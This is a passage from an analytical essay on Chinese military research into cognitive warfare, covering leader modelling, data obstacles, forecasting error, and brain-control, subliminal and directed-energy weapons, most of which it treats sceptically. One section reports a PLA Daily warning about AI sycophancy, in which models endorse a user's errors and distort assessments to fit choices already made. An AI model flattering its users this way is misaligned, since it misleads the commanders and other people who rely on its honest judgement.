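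A Chinese account of a 2012 exercise in the Shenyang military region is closer to the forecast. It mentions a "psychological warfare database" that included the psychological weaknesses of enemy commanders. In 2017 and 2018, Hu Xiaojian, a researcher at Base 311, published profiles of three foreign officials: India's defence minister Nirmala Sitharaman, its foreign secretary Vijay Gokhale and the British foreign secretary Jeremy Hunt. The profiles appeared openly in a journal, and any foreign ministry keeps similar files, so they are informative mainly because Hu worked at Base 311.

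The evidence for modelling leaders is weaker. In 2017 the National University of Defense Technology applied for a patent, granted in 2020, on a method for including the cognitive domain and behaviour in combat simulations. This falls short of modelling a named politician. The university also received a state grant of roughly $125,000 for 2015 to 2018 to study how spatial perception relates to decisions. That research had produced three articles by the end of 2021. The profiles described in GoLaxy's leaked documents were for tailoring social media posts.

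Someone in China has therefore carried out the first step, collection, on a huge scale, and PLA researchers have studied the second. No public source shows a working system that combines all four steps, which fits Takagi's judgement that manipulating senior leaders remained largely theoretical in 2023 and 2024.

### Obstacles inside the PLA

Liu and Zhang promised accurate prediction, but in the same 2016 article they complained that the necessary data was scattered across regions, departments and specialised systems, and that offices obstructed sharing to protect their interests or for security reasons. Chinese officials call these closed stores of data "information islands". PLA Daily had already published a call to eliminate them in 2010.

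Li Ming of the Academy of Military Science wrote in March 2018 that people's cognitive behaviour was "extremely difficult to describe and evaluate" and that modelling the cognitive domain was not yet possible. The PLA can fit its own soldiers with sensors and measure their responses, which Wang, Luo and Liao counted as an advantage for defensive work, but it cannot do this with foreign leaders. Beauchamp-Mustafaga warns that a model built on data from Chinese troops could give wrong answers about foreign leaders, a risk that the PLA literature in the RAND study did not address.

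Qualified staff were also scarce. PLA authors lamented in 2010 that political work had very few people trained in modern psychology and systems engineering, and in 2021 Liao and colleagues were still asking for better-qualified people in languages, big data and new media. Language models have since made translation a much smaller problem. They can also imitate a politician's style of argument from speeches and interviews, which makes a crude cognitive model easy to build. However, a convincing imitation does not reliably predict what the politician will do, and public speeches may leave out the considerations that would decide the matter in private.

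Leaders can also deceive anyone trying to predict them. On 1 April 2021, nearly six months before Li and Li's essay, PLA Daily (2021) warned about false data, using the 1944 Normandy landings as its example. The Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to Calais as to Normandy and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs there, so the Germans could count both accurately and still expect the landing in the wrong place. The article predicted that such deception would spread from people to machines. A leader who suspects that Beijing is modeling them could do much the same, for instance by sounding hesitant whenever Chinese intelligence is likely to be listening.

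Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 PLA-affiliated journals. They chose to look at logistics and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, because earlier research had covered cognitive warfare. The articles concentrated on those two topics, so the lack of leader models in the findings is only weak evidence that the PLA now has other priorities. Writers in the journals still complained of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who understood too little about AI. Wang and colleagues mention cognitive domain warfare as something the PLA may pursue further once it has more advanced AI. They also caution that journal articles may not match what the PLA actually does.

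### Six choices in a row

To forecast a leader's whole sequence of choices in a crisis, a model would need to predict each choice very accurately. Suppose it predicts each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a crisis involves six independent choices. It would then have about a 53 per cent chance of getting the whole sequence right (0.9 to the sixth power). To raise that chance to 90 per cent, it would need to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time on each choice. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published a success rate for a real system.

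A leader's real choices are not independent of one another. If most errors came from one basic misreading of the leader, the model would get the full sequence right more than 53 per cent of the time, but when it failed it would tend to get several choices wrong at once. A plan fixed in advance would work only if every prediction were right, while planners who could stop and revise after each move would need only the next prediction to be right.

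The 90 per cent figure is generous. It is also hard to check, because a president may decide only once whether to defend Taiwan, whereas a weather model can be tested every day.

### If Beijing believed in the tool

Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes three possible futures for Chinese psychological warfare. In the second, a "bold new approach to warfare", China's leaders come to believe they can predict or shape an adversary's decisions, and so adopt a more aggressive foreign policy. The PLA would first have to build the tools, show that they were somewhat accurate and bring them into service. In a war over Taiwan, it would begin with cyberattacks to cut enemy leaders off from most of their information. It would then take a planned series of actions, letting those leaders see just enough to conclude that they were certain to lose. Ideally, they would surrender without fighting.

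Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks such a tool is highly unlikely to work well enough to outwit the United States. The PLA is more likely, though far from certain, to persuade itself that the tool works. That false belief could be more dangerous than the tool itself, because Chinese leaders might then push a rival up to the limit the model had calculated. In one of the study's examples, PLA advisers tell the leadership that Washington will back down if China suddenly knocks out an American aircraft carrier, but Washington sends two more carrier groups instead. Leaders who had planned for an American retreat would have to improvise in the middle of a war, and nobody could predict what they would do.

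The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if officers build a model, leaders trust it, and those leaders then take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Some PLA writing does show the necessary confidence in modeling. In September 2021, a group of wargame designers declared that the decision-making of the human brain was "no longer the forbidden area of modeling". Beauchamp-Mustafaga also sees a fit with the Party's Marxist-Leninist belief that war obeys scientific laws. American enthusiasts of the early 2000s held a similar belief, that superior information would lift the fog of war.

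Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggested watching for more research on predicting behaviour, dedicated funding, statements by senior leaders and reports of the tools being used in exercises. In 2021 there were few if any concrete signs of a dramatic change. The Strategic Support Force, the natural choice to run a project combining cyberattacks with psychological warfare, no longer exists.

PLA Daily's position that a human commander keeps the final decision also counts against the argument. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) ran keyword searches on more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles stating this position rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, faster than articles on AI in general, which rose from 967 to 2,513. However, a commander with the final say can still trust a bad forecast, and Lim acknowledges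 that the counts show what the PLA's leadership authorises in print rather than what officers believe.

The stronger support for the argument is political. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* compares China's position with Russia's before the invasion of Ukraine, arguing that subordinates afraid to deliver bad news could pass on flattering reports, and that AI trained on those reports would repeat the error. Russia's leaders misjudged Ukraine without AI, so AI would make an existing kind of error look objective.

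Purges have since made candour more dangerous. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim found many articles on poor data and a growing number on fabrication, but none that linked officers' fear of the purges to the quality of data for military AI. Lim expects the damage to be worse in systems that rely on human reporting than in those that rely on sensors. A model of a foreign leader would probably be among the worst affected, because much of what Beijing knows about such a person comes from reports written for superiors.

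The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends that the United States and its allies exploit this weakness by acting unpredictably and feeding Chinese models false information. That might spoil a Chinese plan, but it would also create the situation that worries Beauchamp-Mustafaga, in which Beijing discovers during a crisis that its forecast was wrong. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation risk in the PLA literature, so there is not much public evidence that anyone has prepared for this situation.

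### Software that agrees with its user

In June 2026 PLA Daily described another way AI could make commanders overconfident. Its article, summarised in Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, discussed models that tell users what they want to hear, even when this means endorsing obvious errors. Models do this partly because they are trained on human feedback, and people tend to reward answers they like. PLA Daily called this tendency a "severe threat" to a military that was quickly bringing generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. A model could reinforce an officer's prejudices, distort assessments to support a choice already made and leave out the alternatives.

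The article concerned the PLA's own decisions and made no claim about predicting foreign leaders, but it suggests that overconfidence could arise without the specialised tool that the PLA had to develop and prove to sceptical superiors in Beauchamp-Mustafaga's second future. An ordinary assistant that flatters its users could be enough. An officer who already thinks that Taipei would give in to a blockade could ask it for an assessment, receive the same opinion back with reasons attached, and send it up the chain of command as a forecast.

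## Acting directly on the brain

In a PLA Daily essay of 2 June 2020, Guo Yunfei made the boldest of these forecasts, predicting that AI and brain science would let an army act directly on the brain, without needing a message the target could disbelieve. Guo's post as president of the Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University gives the essay special weight.

### Guo's argument

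Guo's prototype of cognitive domain operations is the use of drums and marching feet on ancient battlefields to raise an army's own morale and frighten the enemy. As Naganuma notes, Guo connects this to the old Chinese art of attacking the heart. Guo takes from Friedrich Engels the idea that any technology with a military use will change how people fight. In Guo's account, each technical revolution widens the means of influence. The second brought radio, and the third added images, video and virtual reality. In the fourth, AI makes deception more convincing with synthetic voices and swapped faces. Guo expects brain science, developing alongside AI, to eventually produce operations "with the brain as the direct target".

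The history is sound enough, but a century of better communication channels is little evidence that anyone can build a device that changes a person's neural activity. Radio, television and the internet all carried messages that people could doubt, ignore or switch off, whereas such a device would act on the brain directly.

Guo divides the military uses of brain science into four activities:

- **Reading the brain:** extracting pictures, words and sounds from it, chiefly for intelligence. Guo cites scanners that can recover images a person has seen, and a 2019 study that turned brain signals into speech.
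- **Controlling the brain:** using electricity, magnetism or other stimuli to disrupt or direct neural activity, so that enemy soldiers change orders or drop their weapons.
- **Strengthening the brain:** improving one's own troops through electromagnetic stimulation or neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their brain activity and learn to change it.
- **Resembling the brain:** building chips and robots that process information as neurons do.

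AI has a clear role in reading the brain, where software must find patterns in noisy signals, and in building brain-like machines. Its role in controlling the brain is much vaguer. Guo names no weapon, but cites foreign experiments in steering animals through implanted electrodes and recommends research on systems that can monitor and intervene in thought. Guo also admits that the PLA's theory in this field is weak.

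Other military writers went further. In June 2019 two researchers at China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence company, imagined using signals such as "suicide", "escape" and "surrender" to guide enemy soldiers. Another article that month proposed using small unmanned craft with brain-control weapons to take over an enemy commander's mind instead of killing the commander. The 2017 and 2020 editions of *Science of Military Strategy* also mention weapons that control a target's behaviour, though only as something that "may appear in the future".

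These proposals often don't distinguish between disabling a brain and controlling it. Disabling a brain is easy, since a blow to the head can do it, but making a general issue a particular order is a different problem. Most of the evidence is about disabling.

### Interfaces and drugs

PLA writers have also proposed brain–computer interfaces and drugs that act on the nerves as means of control. A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Some versions also stimulate the brain.

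PLA researchers have studied methods of recording brain activity in some detail. In 2016 a team at Guo's university reviewed electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It proposed matching a person's signals against known emotional patterns to monitor commanders in battle or check whether propaganda was having the intended effect. But none of the PLA work on brain imaging that Beauchamp-Mustafaga read explained how to take such readings from a foreign target. In a 2015 article, civilian researchers, one of them at the arms maker Norinco, said their work would help monitor people's thinking, but their example was improving an intelligence analyst's memory during the interrogation of prisoners.

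In 2019, Feng Zhengzhi and Xu Ke of the PLA's Third Military Medical University predicted that soldiers would begin wearing interfaces, and that an enemy could gain access to the brain by hacking these devices to stimulate chosen areas. They called the weapon a "psycho-virus" and imagined a sentence or an expression that would copy itself inside the mind and damage normal thinking. Hacking a medical or military device is plausible, but the self-copying sentence is a metaphor borrowed from computing. Feng and Xu conceded that they did not know how the damage would occur.

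Drugs can affect the mind, but using them does not require AI. Chinese military interest in them peaked after the 2002 Moscow theatre hostage crisis, which Russian forces ended with an incapacitating gas reportedly based on fentanyl. The rescue contributed to more than 150 deaths. The gas put people to sleep or killed them, but it did not make anyone obey. Feng and a colleague wrote in 2013 that research on incapacitating agents was still "immature" and that attackers could not easily control the dose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, to which China belongs, also forbids most uses of these agents in war.

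### Subliminal messages

In January 2021 Wang Jinxia and Chen Xizhuo described subliminal technology in PLA Daily. The technique uses words, images or sounds that people don't consciously notice, and is meant to change their feelings or behaviour without provoking resistance. Wang and Chen proposed masking speech with music or noise, and thought fast 5G networks and algorithms would let producers insert hidden material into many online videos. They also claimed that sound tuned to the brain's rhythms could induce behaviour in the enemy or leave people briefly unable to act.

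Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology suggested in 2018 that software could help choose the best place in a video to hide a subliminal message. Such a message still reaches the brain through the eyes and ears, so it is closer to propaganda than to the direct control Guo had in mind.

The PLA has put money and staff into this idea. Between 2012 and 2014, a grant from the National Social Science Fund supported 13 researchers at the same university, who produced at least nine articles, six of them in a single issue of the journal *National Defense Technology*. According to its title, the grant was meant to cultivate the "core values of contemporary revolutionary soldiers" through subliminal information. The intended audience was the PLA's own troops. Beauchamp-Mustafaga reported that by 2019 instructors had tried some of the tactics on students at the university in a class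 on the Three Warfares.

Subliminal messaging could also be used against foreigners, and Base 311's engineers listed it among their needs in 2018. But interest seems to have faded. The number of PLA articles on the subject peaked in 2013 and fell steadily after 2016, and Liao Dongsheng's 2018 patent application for subliminal processing and a "subconscious health physiotherapy cabin" was withdrawn. Psychologists have generally found subliminal effects in the laboratory to be small and brief. A hidden image might nudge a thirsty person towards a drink, but persuading a soldier to desert is much harder.

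### Sound, microwaves and lasers

PLA writers have discussed sonic, microwave and laser weapons since the 1990s and early 2000s, well before the current excitement about AI. AI might help aim such a weapon, but the energy the weapon delivers causes the effect on the body.

Sonic weapons would use loud noise, or infrasound too low to hear, to cause disorientation, vomiting or unconsciousness. Some authors claim that matching the sound to the brain's rhythm would make people lose control of their minds. Graduate students at the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences ran animal experiments. A 2015 thesis examined how intense noise affected guinea pigs' bodies and cognition, and a 2017 thesis tested loud medium- and low-frequency tones on miniature pigs. The theses are good evidence of interest in injury from sound, but not of an ability to direct thought. The Chinese Academy of Sciences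 developed a sonic device, reportedly for riot control. Liao, usually an enthusiast, wrote with colleagues in 2021 that infrasonic weapons "still have a long way to go" before they become practical.

Claims about microwaves and other electromagnetic waves go further, on weaker evidence. The 2018 university article stated that low-frequency waves could make the brain release chemicals that control behaviour, and could cause nausea, headaches or even a coma. High-power microwaves can heat tissue, and short pulses can make people hear clicks, but neither effect lets an attacker control someone's decisions.

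The best-known report of China using a microwave weapon came in November 2020 from Jin Canrong, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing. Jin claimed that the PLA had used microwaves that August to drive Indian troops from two hilltops in Ladakh, making them vomit within minutes. The Indian Army called the story baseless, and no public medical or physical evidence supports it. Even if Jin was right, the weapon worked by making soldiers ill rather than by influencing their thinking.

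American staff at the consulate in Guangzhou also reported unexplained symptoms resembling brain injuries, and some left China in June 2018. Early reports blamed microwaves. But in March 2023, most US intelligence agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary had caused such illnesses among American officials around the world.

Lasers are the only devices in this group that the PLA has probably used against people. Since 2018, the US Defense Department has accused the Chinese military of dazzling American pilots near its base in Djibouti and over the East China Sea. Australia has made similar accusations involving its own aircrew. Beauchamp-Mustafaga finds the accusations consistent with the PLA's interest in non-lethal weapons, but considers the psychological intent unclear. A dazzled pilot may turn away and be more reluctant to return. This kind of intimidation is a much older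 idea than Guo's, and there is no public evidence that the dazzling changed any larger decision.

### The "brain-control" listing and the doubters

On 16 December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes. Its notice said they used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, "to include purported brain-control weaponry". Newspapers quoted the phrase widely, often without "purported". The notice described no device, test or deployment, and the government does not have to publish its evidence when it restricts exports. The restriction shows that Washington took the research seriously enough to cut off supplies, but it does not show that a weapon works.

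The term "brain-control weaponry" is also ambiguous. PLA writers usually distinguish *naokong* (脑控), using a brain to control machines, from *kongnao* (控脑), controlling someone else's brain, but even *Science of Military Strategy* does not keep the two terms apart. *Naokong* is a real technology that helps paralysed people and might one day be used to fly drones. A reader who takes the English term to mean *kongnao* could be wrong about what the institutes were doing.

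Members of the academy have disagreed about whether such weapons are feasible. He Fuchu, then its dean, predicted in 2015 that biotechnology would produce weapons able to interfere with consciousness and control it precisely. In February 2019, however, three of its researchers attacked the fashion for "neocortical warfare", an American concept of the 1990s that some PLA authors had turned into a plan for interfering with the enemy's cerebral cortex. They found that foreign researchers had largely abandoned the concept by 2004, whereas Chinese authors took it up in 2005 and were still writing about it in 2016. They singled out Feng for assuming, without investigating, that progress in brain science would make the weapon possible. The PLA's Science and Technology Commission funded both the critique and, through a different programme, Feng's article on the psycho-virus, so its funding is weak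 evidence that senior officers believed either side.

Some of the field's supposed precedents are just as doubtful. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found 28 Chinese publications from 1997 to 2021 that mentioned a story about US forces projecting an image of Jesus into a sandstorm in Somalia. Zeng Huafeng claimed in PLA Daily in 2017 that the United States had already used brain-control weapons in Iraq, and cited a Pentagon plan that Beauchamp-Mustafaga could not identify. Authors could use such stories to present work on a speculative weapon as an effort to catch up with the United States.

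PLA Daily also printed doubts. On 10 August 2021, fourteen months after Guo's essay, Mao Weihao wrote in the newspaper that brain science would be hard to put to military use soon. Naganuma cites Mao's essay as a contrast to the more ambitious ones. Mao's objection was about timing, so Guo could still be right eventually, but the newspaper's contributors disagreed about whether the technology was close.

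### What interfaces can do, and for whom

Guo's forecast has held up well on reading brain signals. In August 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that electrodes implanted in the brain of a man with motor neurone disease let him speak through a computer with about 97 per cent of words correct. AI models turned the signals from his attempts to speak into text. In June 2025 Chinese researchers announced that a man who had lost all four limbs could play chess and racing games through an implant. Both men had agreed to surgery and wanted the computer to interpret their signals correctly.

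Reading brain activity is harder without that cooperation. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used a brain scanner and a language model to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or imagined. Each volunteer first spent about 16 hours in the scanner to train the software on their brain activity. The software performed poorly on other people, and volunteers could spoil the result by silently naming animals or telling themselves another story. Better AI may shorten the training, but it cannot supply a signal that the sensor has not picked up. The brain's magnetic field, measured just outside the head, is hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so an instrument across a battlefield would detect almost nothing.

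Controlling a person also requires sending a signal into the brain. Doctors can do this at close range. A magnetic coil held against the scalp can make a finger twitch, and electrodes implanted to treat Parkinson's disease sometimes alter a patient's mood or impulsiveness. These effects are the best support for Guo's belief that outside stimuli can change how people think. But beyond a short distance, the coil's field weakens with the cube of the distance, so it is a thousand times weaker at ten metres than at one. Microwaves travel further, but they spread through tissue and don't target the particular cells involved in a choice.

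Even with a perfect beam, an attacker would not know what to stimulate. Nobody has identified a pattern of brain activity that corresponds to a decision to surrender in every officer, and such a decision draws on memories, loyalties and beliefs that differ from one officer to the next. The attacker would need a map of one unwilling officer's brain, which currently can't be made without that officer's cooperation, and would then have to stimulate the brain precisely enough to produce one decision rather than just confusion.

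Giordano and Schmidle (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace*, are more hopeful about the technology. Writing for the US National Defense University, they expect drugs, microbes and directed sound or electromagnetic energy to act on brain networks with increasing precision. They also want the US government to fund a ten-year research programme, so they have reason to stress the promise. Yet they acknowledge that most cognitive warfare still works indirectly, through media and other people, and they give no example of a device that has steered an unwilling person's decision.

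The nearer-term military uses are therefore on an army's own soldiers. PLA authors have proposed using brain measurements to select and train special forces, and brain stimulation to keep pilots alert. If soldiers routinely wore equipment that could stimulate the brain as well as record from it, the hacking that Feng and Xu imagined would become a more realistic danger than a weapon aimed at the brain from a distance.
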